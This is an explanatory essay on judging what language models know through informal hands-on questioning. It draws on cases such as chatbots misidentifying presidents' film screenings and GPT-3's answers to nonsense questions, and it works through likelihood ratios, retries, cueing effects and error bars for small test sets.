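# Hands-on probing of language models as evidence of what they know and do not know

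## What hands-on probing is, and what it means for a model to know something

Hands-on probing means judging a language model by questioning it yourself, choosing questions freely and without a fixed scoring plan. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and chat products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. Many people call the practice vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82% of the 51 mostly technical users who answered its survey had done it. The alternative is systematic probing, where the tester sets the questions, their wordings, the number of repetitions and the scoring rules before reading any answer. People use both methods to find out what a model knows and where its knowledge stops, and what either method shows depends on what "knows" means.

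### A session on presidents and films

In August 2025, the week after OpenAI released GPT-5, a journalist who had studied American presidents' film-watching since 2012 tested several chatbots on the subject. Almost all the questions in the account, Gizmodo's *Why AI Shouldn’t Replace Historians Anytime Soon*, were about which film a given president watched on a given day. For Eisenhower on 11 August 1954, the journalist had a copy of the White House projectionist's log, which listed *River of No Return*. ChatGPT found no record of a screening. Microsoft's Copilot, in its quick mode, named a documentary about Helen Keller. In its slower research mode, it produced more than 3,500 words in favour of *Suddenly*, a Frank Sinatra film that did not reach cinemas until that October.

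The journalist then traced the errors to their sources. Copilot's quick mode gave 12 February 1971 as the date Nixon watched *Patton* and linked to a schedule in the National Archives. The schedule lists no film, though a businessman named T.F. Patton appears in a related document. Quick mode also gave 15 June 1985 as the date Reagan watched *Rambo: First Blood Part II*, but the linked page stated only that Reagan was president that day and that *Rambo* led the box office. In research mode, Copilot got both films right but added new mistakes.

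The journalist concluded that the chatbots could put together what is readily available on the internet but lacked what historians find in archives. The answers fit that conclusion only loosely, since Copilot's quick mode and the search chatbot Perplexity both missed Nixon's film, which a 2004 book records.

### Four steps from answers to a verdict

Drawing a conclusion about what a model knows from hands-on probing takes four steps: choosing questions, getting answers, judging them, and generalising to questions the model wasn't asked. An error in any of these steps can make the conclusion wrong.

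The journalist chose dated screenings, some easy to find with a web search and some not, and a different mix would have produced a different rate of success. In *I asked ChatGPT…*, a post on a website about word histories, an etymologist describes choosing questions more defensively. On 28 May 2025 the etymologist asked ChatGPT's research tool about "firework" and "agree to disagree", having drafted entries on both but published neither, so that the tool could not simply find the answers in them. The next question often depends on the last reply, which a fixed list of questions would not allow. Willison (2025) relays the case of a historian who tested a model on sources from his own field, then asked for its most innovative arguments. He found them well-informed but predictable, about what a class of graduate students would produce.

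Even obtaining a chatbot's answer takes some care, because the answer can depend on the settings used. Copilot gave different answers to the same question in its two modes, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, named Eisenhower's film only after the journalist clicked a button marked "think harder".

Judging requires a key, and a good one. When the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2023) had a student put twenty questions to ChatGPT, one of them asked how many chapters there are in Leon Uris's novel *The Haj*. The answer gave 51 chapters in three parts of 18, 17 and 16. The sum is correct and the numbers are invented: the book has 77. Knuth remarked on how much credibility the confident tone lent to the nonsense. His own correction contains a slip, since it puts the number of parts at four and then lists five. (His session also shows that the border between the two kinds of probing is a matter of degree.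 He composed all the questions before seeing an answer, which is systematic, and then judged each reply as it struck him.)

Testers take the largest liberties when they generalise. The etymologist's tool gave "firework" a wrong origin, a first date about half a century too late and apparently fabricated quotations, but it did decently on "agree to disagree". The etymologist conceded that the exercise amounted to playing around, yet concluded from these two questions that the tool was worse than useless for such research and that no language model could ever do it adequately. Verdicts can also become outdated. Knuth (2026), in *Claude’s Cycles*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

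### How an answer arises

A prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including instructions that the user may not see. From the prompt the model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, a word or a piece of one). The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. Khan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, give the example of the prompt "Einstein was born in the year". The right continuation, 1879, has some probability, and so do 1878 and 1880. Where an answer *y* consists of several tokens, its probability after a prompt σ is the product of the steps:

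P(y | σ) = P(y₁ | σ) × P(y₂ | y₁, σ) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, σ) × …

Sampling means drawing the answer at random from these probabilities. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60% to 1879, 30% to 1878 and 10% to 1880. A user who asks once has a 40% chance of getting a wrong year, and another user with the same prompt may get a different answer. A setting called temperature (T) sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.7 they become about 69%, 26% and 5%, and as T approaches zero, the probability of 1879 approaches 100%. Knuth was sent an answer from GPT-4 at "Temperature 0.7" and added "whatever that means". Most users of chat products are in the same position, because the product's maker chooses the setting for them.

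Developers build language models in two stages. The first, pre-training on a large body of text, produces a base model, which only continues documents. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as if the text were a printed quiz. The second stage, post-training, uses example conversations and ratings of answers to turn the base model into a chat model, which replies. This difference affects how one can test whether a model knows a fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, note that a post-trained model asked to complete a sentence may do so plausibly without stating the fact being tested, so they also ask a direct question after the same passage.

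Base models are also sensitive to the format of a prompt. Khan and colleagues tested whether Llama2-7B, a small open model, could give the birth year of the physicist Peter Grünberg, 1939, changing only the prompt between trials. The model gave the right year when the prompt was "Peter Grünberg was born in". It gave 2007 when the prompt was a bare list of Einstein's name, his birth year and Grünberg's name. When the list began with four correct pairs of names and years, the model gave the right year, but when three of the four years were false, it gave 2007 again.

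The same researchers compared 49 open models, including base models and instruction-tuned versions, and report that tuning reduced the number of facts they could extract. Post-training may therefore make some facts harder to reach. But part of the drop may come from their method, which relies on bare lists, a format closer to a document than to a conversation. The models are also several generations old.

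### The model and the product around it

Someone typing into a chat window is testing a whole system, of which the model is only one part. The company may put its own instructions before the user's question, and users generally do not see them. Researchers can publish theirs. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) told their model, "You are a helpful chatbot that aims to be truthful." A commercial product may also add notes from earlier conversations, a feature usually called memory, and it may search the web and add the results to the prompt before the model responds.

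After Gizmodo published its article about the session, a reader noticed that ChatGPT now answered the Eisenhower question correctly. The journalist tried again and got the right film, with the article itself cited as the source. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in the meantime. ChatGPT's search function had found the new article. Grok's correct answer had also drawn on the journalist's own writing, a post from 2019.

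Search may also explain the etymologist's two results. The good answer, on "agree to disagree", linked to web pages that contain all its quotations. The bad answer cited the *Oxford English Dictionary* as if the tool had consulted it that day, but it gave a date of 1575, while the dictionary's first quotation is from 1528. The product seems to have searched for the first answer and relied on the model's training for the second, though we can't confirm this from the answers alone. The etymologist attributed the difference to how much commentary on each term exists online, which is consistent with this explanation.

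The whole system is the right thing to test when deciding whether to use a product. To find out what the model learned in training, a tester has to remove the other parts by switching off search and memory, starting a fresh conversation, or using the developer's programming interface, which gives more control over the prompt. Testers can also be unsure which model they are testing. Gizmodo's journalist complained that ChatGPT did not make clear which model was answering a given question.

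### Four senses of "the model knows X"

Even for the model alone, without the rest of the system, "it knows X" can mean four things. An example from Calderon and colleagues, the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, helps distinguish these meanings.

| What "knows" means | How to test it | With the Oasis fact |
|---|---|---|
| The model can produce X under some prompt | Supply a passage like those it met in training, cut off just before the fact | An encyclopedia text on the band breaks off before the club's name |
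| It produces X under ordinary prompts | Ask as a user would | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" |
| It produces X consistently across wordings | Rephrase the question and turn it round | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" |
| It uses X in reasoning | Set a task that needs the fact without asking for it | "Plan a tour of the places where well-known British bands first performed" |

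A model can complete the encyclopedia text but fail the plain question, because the text provides about a hundred words of helpful context around the gap. It can also name the club when asked about the band but not the band when asked about the club, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. It could also answer every direct question correctly and still leave the Boardwalk off the tour.

Calderon and colleagues define part of this exactly. They draw eight answers to each question and compute a grade, g(q), which is the number of correct answers divided by the total of correct and incorrect ones. A model "encodes" a fact if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the original context. It "knows" the fact only if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on all four test questions, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Yet they failed to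 recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they had to answer at once, and 11–12% even when they could first write out intermediate steps. The share of facts that a model "knows" can therefore differ by some thirty percentage points depending on the definition, even for the same model and the same facts. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the models probably encode a smaller share of more obscure facts.

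Direction mattered in these tests, but the researchers found no significant effect of wording across 104 statistical comparisons. Because this result concerns averages, a model could still get a particular fact right with one phrasing and wrong with another. Fierro and colleagues illustrate this with a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg.

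In the weakest sense, a model knows X if some prompt gets it to produce X. This definition needs a safeguard, because a sufficiently helpful prompt reveals the answer. Khan and colleagues point to earlier work in which "x is elected y" brought out more facts about people's positions than "x has the position of y". The word "elected" rules out professors and favours presidents, so some of the knowledge was in the prompt.

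To illustrate how a model uses a fact in reasoning, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, whether platypuses are mammals, and it said yes. It also said that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The two claims about eggs imply that a platypus is not a mammal. Under a strict definition, knowing a fact excludes believing anything that contradicts it, so the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. Under a looser definition, which requires only that its related beliefs be right most of the time, it does. The strict verdict seems harsh, because many people who know what a platypus is would also agree that mammals do not lay eggs. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model correctly described the platypus as a mammal without all the usual features.

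Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as knowledge. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and 54% of the philosophers said that language models don't currently know anything, compared with 31% of the computer scientists. The four senses don't depend on the answer, because each describes what a model does under a stated test. Researchers also look for hidden knowledge, which is detectable in a model's internal states but absent from its answers.

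### Not knowing, and recognising it

A known unknown is something a model recognises it does not know. An unknown unknown is something it does not know but answers questions about as if it did, as Copilot did with *Suddenly*. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

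These terms change how one scores a session. Gizmodo's journalist wrote that GPT-5 "flopped" because it found no record of a film for any of seven presidents, but credited it for not making one up. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) defines factuality as answering accurately about what the training data contained and avoiding claims about what they did not, so it would count not making up a film as half of factuality.

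Repeating a question exposes some kinds of ignorance but misses others. *KScope* (2025) classifies a model's knowledge of a question by the set of answers it favours. If the set contains every possible answer, the knowledge is absent, and the model's answers will vary when the question is repeated. If the set contains a single wrong answer, the knowledge is "consistent wrong", and a tester with no independent source to check against could ask ten times and become more convinced of the wrong answer each time.

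## What a single right or wrong answer shows

However long a session lasts, the tester has to decide how much each answer shows. Between 2020 and 2022, several people argued publicly about what GPT-3's replies to nonsense questions showed. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to a limited group of testers in 2020.

### Two years of nonsense questions

The software engineer Kevin Lacker put several dozen questions to GPT-3 and published the results as *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). GPT-3 was a base model, so he needed a prompt that looked like a quiz already under way. He used one suggested by OpenAI, which contained a handful of sensible questions, each followed by a correct answer in a full sentence. GPT-3 answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight, but also that the sun has one and Lacker's foot has two. Asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered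 two. Asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it answered Queen Elizabeth I. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to object to a nonsense question or say that it had no answer. He added that its behaviour could change drastically with the prompt, and that his own prompt contained no examples of nonsense.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter with a different prompt. It introduced a conversation with "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and it gave two examples of nonsense. With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected such questions. When the blogger Arram Sabeti, who describes the exchange in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, asked about the prompt, Cammarata said he hadn't tried many and might have got lucky. His result showed that GPT-3 could reject nonsense under some prompt, but not that it would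 still accept sensible questions.

Sabeti checked both by lengthening the list of examples, setting the temperature to zero so that GPT-3 always picked the most probable word, and scoring 51 questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of the 15 nonsense questions. The exception was a question about the volume of a square, which people also ask in earnest. It accepted 29 of the 36 sensible questions, and five of its seven mistakes were on questions it had no way to answer, such as one asking for the password to Google co-founder Larry Page's email account. The 29 include "How does a computer hard drive work?", which GPT-3 at first rejected. Sabeti noticed that both "how" questions among his examples were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, asked again and got a correct answer.

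He then rewrote his nonsense examples as sensible questions in similar words. GPT-3 found the square root of 16 but rejected "How do you spackle a wall?" and "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" So it was sorting questions partly by how closely they resembled the examples.

In 2022 *The Economist* published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, in which the cognitive scientist listed nine questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. GPT-3 answered that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016, and that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Another question, about the record for walking across the English Channel, is less absurd than it looks, since a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in 2015. Hofstadter called the answers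 "cluelessly clueless" and inferred that GPT-3 had no concepts at all. He argued that the people it impressed had asked questions whose answers are in publicly available text.

Hofstadter observed much the same thing as Lacker, but his conclusion went far further. It is also harder to check than Lacker's, because Hofstadter's essay includes neither the prompt nor the number of questions he and Bender tried.

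A user of the LessWrong forum called rictic answered him with a new version of Cammarata's prompt. In it, rictic told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that actually happened, according to Willison's *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. rictic tossed a coin before each question to decide whether to make it real or nonsense, and reported that GPT-3 told them apart reliably. Hofstadter and Bender had therefore seen only how GPT-3 responded when nobody had mentioned nonsense, which doesn't show whether it could recognise nonsense.

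Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was really separating the ordinary from the unusual. He also saw a flaw in the prompt, because people might say "yo be real" to a meaningful question if they had no hope of answering it. So he allowed three replies and gave an example of each: the answer, "I don't know", and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. Sabeti had proposed much the same experiment to see whether GPT-3 could learn the difference between nonsense and ignorance.

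Davis published every question he asked with this prompt, about 25. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It replied "I don't know" to many easy ones, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it gave a definite answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis thought it told the three categories apart better than chance but was "certainly not reliable", and he warned that his sample was very small.

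He also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt, which doesn't mention "I don't know". GPT-3 now gave wrong answers to the ones it had previously answered with "I don't know". So at least some of its confident errors depended on a prompt that didn't offer that answer as an option.

### Gwern's principle

During the first round of this argument, in July 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern reported that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, some other prompt and settings eventually worked. Sabeti also wrote in another post, *GPT-3* (2020), that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

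The principle makes sense for a base model, because many of the documents it learned to continue contain mistakes, jokes and bad writing. It can produce a poor answer because a poor answer fits the text so far. Sabeti demonstrated this with short stories. He kept the title and the author's name fixed and changed only the line above them, which announced an award-winning story, a plain short story, one that its writer hoped readers would "plz enjoy", or one from the website fanfiction.net. In the five results he printed for each, the fanfiction stories had more spelling and grammar mistakes than the award-winning ones, so those mistakes aren't evidence that GPT-3 couldn't spell.

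Lacker's prompt had a similar effect. After several serious answers, the most likely continuation is another serious answer, even to a question about the sun's eyes. Earlier replies also stay in the prompt throughout a conversation, so one absurd answer makes the next more likely. If Hofstadter and Bender asked their nine questions in a single conversation, the nine answers are much weaker evidence than nine separate failures.

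A right answer doesn't prove that a model knows something, because the model can be right by luck. A wrong answer is still some evidence that it doesn't know. How strong the evidence is in either case depends on the question.

### Weighing one answer

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true:

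likelihood ratio = P(result | the model knows) / P(result | the model is guessing)

The tester multiplies their odds from before seeing the answer by this ratio to get their odds afterwards. The probabilities in the table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation. They allow for a model sometimes missing a fact it knows, because of unlucky sampling or an unhelpful prompt.

| Question | Right if the model knows | Right if it guesses | Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer |
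|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name, with no options given | 70% | 1% | 70 to 1 for knowledge | about 3 to 1 against |
| Yes or no | 90% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 for knowledge | 5 to 1 against |

A model that knows the name gets it wrong 30% of the time, and a model that guesses gets it wrong 99% of the time, so a wrong name is about 3.3 times as likely if the model is guessing. For the yes/no question, the figures are 10% and 50%. A tester who starts out 50% confident that the model knows the answer should be about 99% confident after a correct name and 23% confident after a wrong one. With the yes/no question, the same tester should be 64% confident after a right answer and 17% confident after a wrong one.

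Gwern's principle therefore holds up well for names, dates of birth and other answers that are hard to guess. For yes/no questions, however, a wrong answer is stronger evidence than a right one. Davis's seven definite answers show how weak the evidence from right answers can be when each question has only two possible answers. On the assumptions in the table, five right and two wrong give a likelihood ratio of 1.8⁵ / 5², or about 0.76, which is very slightly *against* GPT-3 knowing that sort of thing. A tossed coin would do at least as well 23% of the time.

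Likelihood ratios also make Cammarata's objection to Lacker's test more precise. Suppose GPT-3 could recognise nonsense but, after a run of serious answers, would say so only 5% of the time, while a model without this ability would object 1% of the time by accident. The straight answer Lacker got would then have a probability of 95% if GPT-3 had the ability and 99% if it didn't. The ratio is 1.04 to 1 against the ability, so the answer about the sun's eye is almost no evidence of whether GPT-3 can recognise nonsense. It is still good evidence of what GPT-3 would do for someone using the standard prompt.

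The ratio also depends on the rival explanation. GPT-3 might reply "yo be real" when asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast. That reply favours the explanation that GPT-3 recognises nonsense over the explanation that it replies at random. But Davis's explanation, that GPT-3 picks out whatever is unusual, predicts the same reply as recognition does, so the ratio between those two is 1 to 1. A hundred more questions like that one would not distinguish between them. The question about muses and planets does, because it is unusual but meaningful, and only Davis's explanation predicts that GPT-3 would reject it.

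Hofstadter's defenders can fairly reply that rictic made the task much easier by announcing that there would be nonsense. Suppose that one question in 1,000 is nonsense in ordinary text. To be 80% sure that a particular question was nonsense, a reader would need clues that favoured nonsense by about 4,000 to 1. With rictic's coin, the chance of nonsense was already one in two, so clues of 4 to 1 would be enough. The pairing of "transported" with "Egypt" might supply that, without any grasp of how large countries and bridges are. rictic's result refutes the claim that GPT-3 couldn't tell such questions from sensible ones at all, but it doesn't establish the understanding that Hofstadter had in mind, which would let a model notice nonsense unprompted.

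### What retries do to the evidence

Testers who dislike an answer often ask again. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a discussion on LessWrong, one of them reported getting "amazingly coherent answers" by rerunning about one input in every four or five. If each try has a probability *p* of giving the right answer, and the tries are independent, then

P(at least one right answer in *n* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

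| Source of the right answer | Chance on one try | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| The model holds the fact, but this prompt brings it out only sometimes | 30% | 97% |
| It guesses a name | 1% | 10% |
| It guesses among four options | 25% | 94% |
| It guesses yes or no | 50% | 99.9% |

The top row supports Gwern. Someone who asks once has a 70% chance of missing an answer that would almost certainly appear in ten tries. In the bottom two rows, though, a model that knows nothing will also give the right answer eventually, so an eventual right answer to a question with two or four options is not evidence of knowledge. With enough tries, a model can also guess a name correctly. If it has a 1% chance on each try, it will produce the name at least once in 300 tries 95% of the time.

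Much of the damage comes from reporting only the success. A reader who sees one correct name, and assumes that the tester asked once, will count it at 30 to 1 in favour of knowledge (30% against 1%). If it was the only right answer in ten tries, the correct figure is

(0.3 × 0.7⁹) / (0.01 × 0.99⁹) ≈ 1.3

or 1.3 to 1, which is almost nothing. Three right answers in ten would count about 2,400 to 1. Ten wrong answers in ten would count 32 to 1 against knowledge, so sampling can supply quite good evidence of absence, at least for that prompt. What a reader needs is the number of tries and the number of successes.

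These figures assume that each try starts in a fresh conversation with the temperature above zero, since at zero all ten answers will normally be the same. Retrying corrects only for random sampling errors. If the prompt steers the model towards a wrong answer, repeating it will mostly produce more wrong answers.

Selective retesting causes the same problem on a larger scale. In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published a critique of GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. They conceded that their sample was small, because OpenAI had not given them access and a colleague had to run the tests for them, but they reported major problems in every domain of reasoning they had tried. Some of the failures were open to dispute. The blogger nostalgebraist asked how they could call a sentence about "the spirit of the season" meaningless without knowing which season it was.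 In 2022 another blogger, Scott Alexander, took six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed and ran them on a newer version. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer.

An unchanged model could produce similar apparent progress. If it had an even chance on each of the six questions, it would get four or more right about a third of the time. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that Alexander retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. When they reran all 80 examples, the success rate was 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. Some answers had got worse. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Davis and Marcus also found the newer answers much less bizarre, a real change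 that their strict marking hardly reflects.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

False successes can come from unintended cues as well as from luck. In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans's questioners unknowingly made small movements when he reached the right number, and that he stopped tapping when he saw them. Hans did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight.

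A tester in a chat window can give the same sort of help, usually by asking "Are you sure?" after a wrong answer but not after a right one. Suppose that a model knows nothing about a yes/no question and switches its answer 80% of the time when challenged. It is right at first in 50% of conversations and switches from wrong to right in another 40%, so it ends up right in 90%. That equals the rate the earlier table assumed for a model that knows the answer and gets no help. With the same help, a model that knows the answer would end up right 98% of the time. A right final answer would then favour knowledge by only about 1.1 to 1, because the tester supplied most of the information by choosing when to object.

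Testers can avoid steering a model towards the right answer by scoring its first answer, or by challenging every answer in the same words, whether it is right or wrong. It also helps if the person asking doesn't know the answer and someone else does the marking. Pressing for a better reply is sensible when the aim is to get work done, but it is a problem when the tester credits the model with the result. For example, the journalist who got Grok to identify the right film by clicking "think harder" already had the projectionist's log, and so knew when to stop.

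Anyone who improves a prompt after seeing the errors is in a similar position. Sabeti knew that a question about hard drives was sensible, and he adjusted his examples until GPT-3 accepted it. When GPT-3 rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?", he tried two more wordings, and GPT-3 answered the second, "How do I learn to play piano?", with "Practice." He reported these changes, so readers can allow for them. A fair test of a revised prompt uses questions that the tester has not already tried on the model.

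The wording of a question can also hint at the answer. Davis asked whether a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, almost two years ahead, and GPT-3 correctly said yes. That answer alone is weak evidence of knowledge, because people rarely ask about a particular city and day unless something is due to happen there. Davis then asked about 7 April, and GPT-3 said yes again. It may have associated Buffalo with an eclipse that month, or it may have been agreeing with the question. Either way, it did not reliably know the date. A twin question with the opposite answer takes almost no effort to add, and it exposes any model that agrees with whatever it reads.

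Whether a memorised answer counts as a false success depends on what the tester claims. If the claim is that a model knows the capital of California, it doesn't matter that the answer came from a web page, but it matters a good deal if the claim is that the model can reason. Lacker guessed that GPT-3 knew about giraffes' eyes because some page in its training data mentions them, so he looked for comparisons too mundane for anyone to have written down. GPT-3 correctly said that an elephant is heavier than a mouse, but it also said that a pencil is heavier than a toaster, its only mistake in five such questions.

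GPT-3 wrote a correct line of code for reversing a list, one of the most common tasks in programming tutorials. But when he gave it a list of eight numbers to reverse, it put them in the wrong order. The correct code showed only that GPT-3 could produce that line, not that it could reverse a list itself.

Famous test questions also become less reliable over time, because the questions and discussions of their answers can end up in the training data of later models, which researchers call contamination. The questions of Lacker, Hofstadter and Davis have been public for years, so a right answer from a recent model may come from an article about GPT-3's mistakes. New questions of the same kind avoid this problem and are needed to test how current models handle nonsense.

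### Showing that a model cannot do something

Nobody can refute the claim that some prompt would get a model to do a task, because there is always another prompt to try. Critics of Gwern's principle object that it makes the opposite claim, "it cannot do this", unfalsifiable. Strictly, a single genuine success would refute that claim, but the critics have a point. If every failure is treated as the tester's fault, people who doubt a model's abilities can never win the argument, however much evidence they collect.

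Gwern reports that a working prompt eventually turned up in most cases, but gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many tries it took. The search also relied on someone who could recognise the right answer and so knew when to stop. A user who doesn't know the answer can't search this way, so knowledge that appears only under the twentieth prompt is of little use to them, even if the model has it.

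Anyone who claims that a model can't do something should state how much elicitation they tried, meaning the effort spent on prompts, examples, repeated tries or training to bring out what the model can do. Anyone with access could check the claim that "GPT-3 did not recognise nonsense under OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, with no examples of nonsense", and Cammarata's result doesn't contradict it. The broader claim that "GPT-3 cannot recognise nonsense" is impossible to settle. Davis and Marcus did this well in 2022, naming the model version, the temperature (0.7) and the maximum answer length, and printing the prompts. Hofstadter's essay gives none of the settings, so his examples can't support the general conclusion he drew from them.

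A wrong answer is also stronger evidence of ignorance when the tester has made more effort to elicit the right one. In the earlier example, a model that knew a name would produce it 70% of the time, so a wrong answer counted about 3 to 1 against knowledge. Suppose that better prompts and a few worked examples raise the 70% to 95%. A model that knows the name would now give a wrong answer only 5% of the time, so a wrong answer counts about 20 to 1 against knowledge. Repeated failures can therefore build a case that the model lacks a fact, provided that the tester has shown that the method works on facts the model does know. Without that check, a long list of failed prompts may only mean that they all share the same fault.

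No amount of effort rules out a better prompt, and a model may hold an answer internally that it never produces. But testers can report whether extra effort was still helping when they stopped. When Sabeti added two examples to his prompt, GPT-3 immediately handled the question about hard drives correctly, which suggests that its earlier failure was weak evidence of a limitation. He also tried three different sensible questions about Hawaii's rainbows, the last of them with an answer that is easy to find online, and GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to all three. Those failures are better evidence of a real limitation, though only under a prompt whose examples of nonsense still included one about rainbows and Hawaii. The obvious next test would have been to remove that example.

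## How many questions are needed, and which ones

Knuth judged ChatGPT on twenty questions, Lacker judged GPT-3 on several dozen, and the etymologist condemned a research tool based on two. Sessions this short can expose a large weakness, but they reveal little about small error rates.

An error rate applies only to a particular population of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger collection that nobody has written out. The tester uses the model's results on the sample to estimate how it would do on the whole collection.

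### Twenty right answers in a row

If a model's error rate is *e*, and the questions are independent (the result on one doesn't change the odds on the next), then

P(no errors in *n* questions) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

A model that is wrong 10% of the time gets through twenty questions without a mistake in 12% of sessions, so a perfect score doesn't rule that model out. A model that is wrong 20% of the time manages it in only about 1% of sessions. Statisticians usually reject any error rate that would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *e* gives the highest rate that survives:

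*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The shortcut on the right works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Questions, all answered correctly | Highest error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single mistake in twenty raises the limit from 14% to 22%.

The 95% describes the method, which would set the limit too low at most 5% of the time if someone used it on many models. To state a probability about one model, the tester must also assume how likely each error rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely, twenty right answers out of twenty make it 95% probable that the model's error rate is below about 13%.

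These limits apply only to the population the questions came from. Even a perfect score on the Gizmodo journalist's film questions would have shown little about the chatbots' knowledge of treaties or elections. A limit of 1% also requires an answer key that is wrong less than 1% of the time, and even published question sets don't guarantee that.

### Error bars for short sessions

Most sessions produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. The standard error bar for a share of right answers *p* is

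*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Miller recommends this method. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The method gives a range of 28% to 72% for ten right answers out of twenty, 85% to 105% for nineteen, and exactly 100%, with no uncertainty, for twenty.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 test results for imaginary models whose true accuracy they had set themselves, then counted how often each type of error bar contained the true value. With 100 questions, the standard 95% bars contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend either a Bayesian interval, which begins with an assumption like the one above, or the Wilson interval, from 1927:

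( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The usual error bar estimates the size of random variation from the score itself, so it has zero width when the score is perfect. Wilson's interval instead contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising.

| Right out of 20 | Standard error bar | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
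| 10 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

(The last row allows an error rate of 16% instead of 14% because the interval divides its 5% risk between the two ends.)

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. In one of Miller's examples, a coding test with 164 questions and an invented score of 83.6%, the ends of the two intervals differ by less than a percentage point. With twenty questions the choice matters, and Wilson's interval is better. Even then, a tester who gets ten right answers out of twenty can't tell whether the model is right on a third of such questions or two thirds.

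### Telling two models apart

People often try the same few questions on two chatbots and declare a winner. Suppose one model would answer 70% of a large collection of questions correctly and the other 75%. If a tester draws a separate set of twenty questions for each model, the worse model will score higher about 30% of the time and tie about 13% of the time.

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions that a reliable comparison needs. For separate sets of questions and one answer to each, it comes to

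*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For accuracies of 70% and 75%, the middle term is 0.21 + 0.1875 = 0.3975 and the difference squared is 0.0025, so each model needs about 1,250 questions. With twenty questions each, the gap must be at least nearly 40 points, such as 50% against 88%, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

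Giving both models the same questions helps, because hard questions tend to be hard for both and their effect partly cancels out. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the number of questions needed falls from 1,250 to about 625. Miller's example needs 969 questions to detect a gap of three points. It uses the same questions for both models. It also scores the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, which removes the randomness of sampling answers, but most people using a chat window can't see those probabilities.

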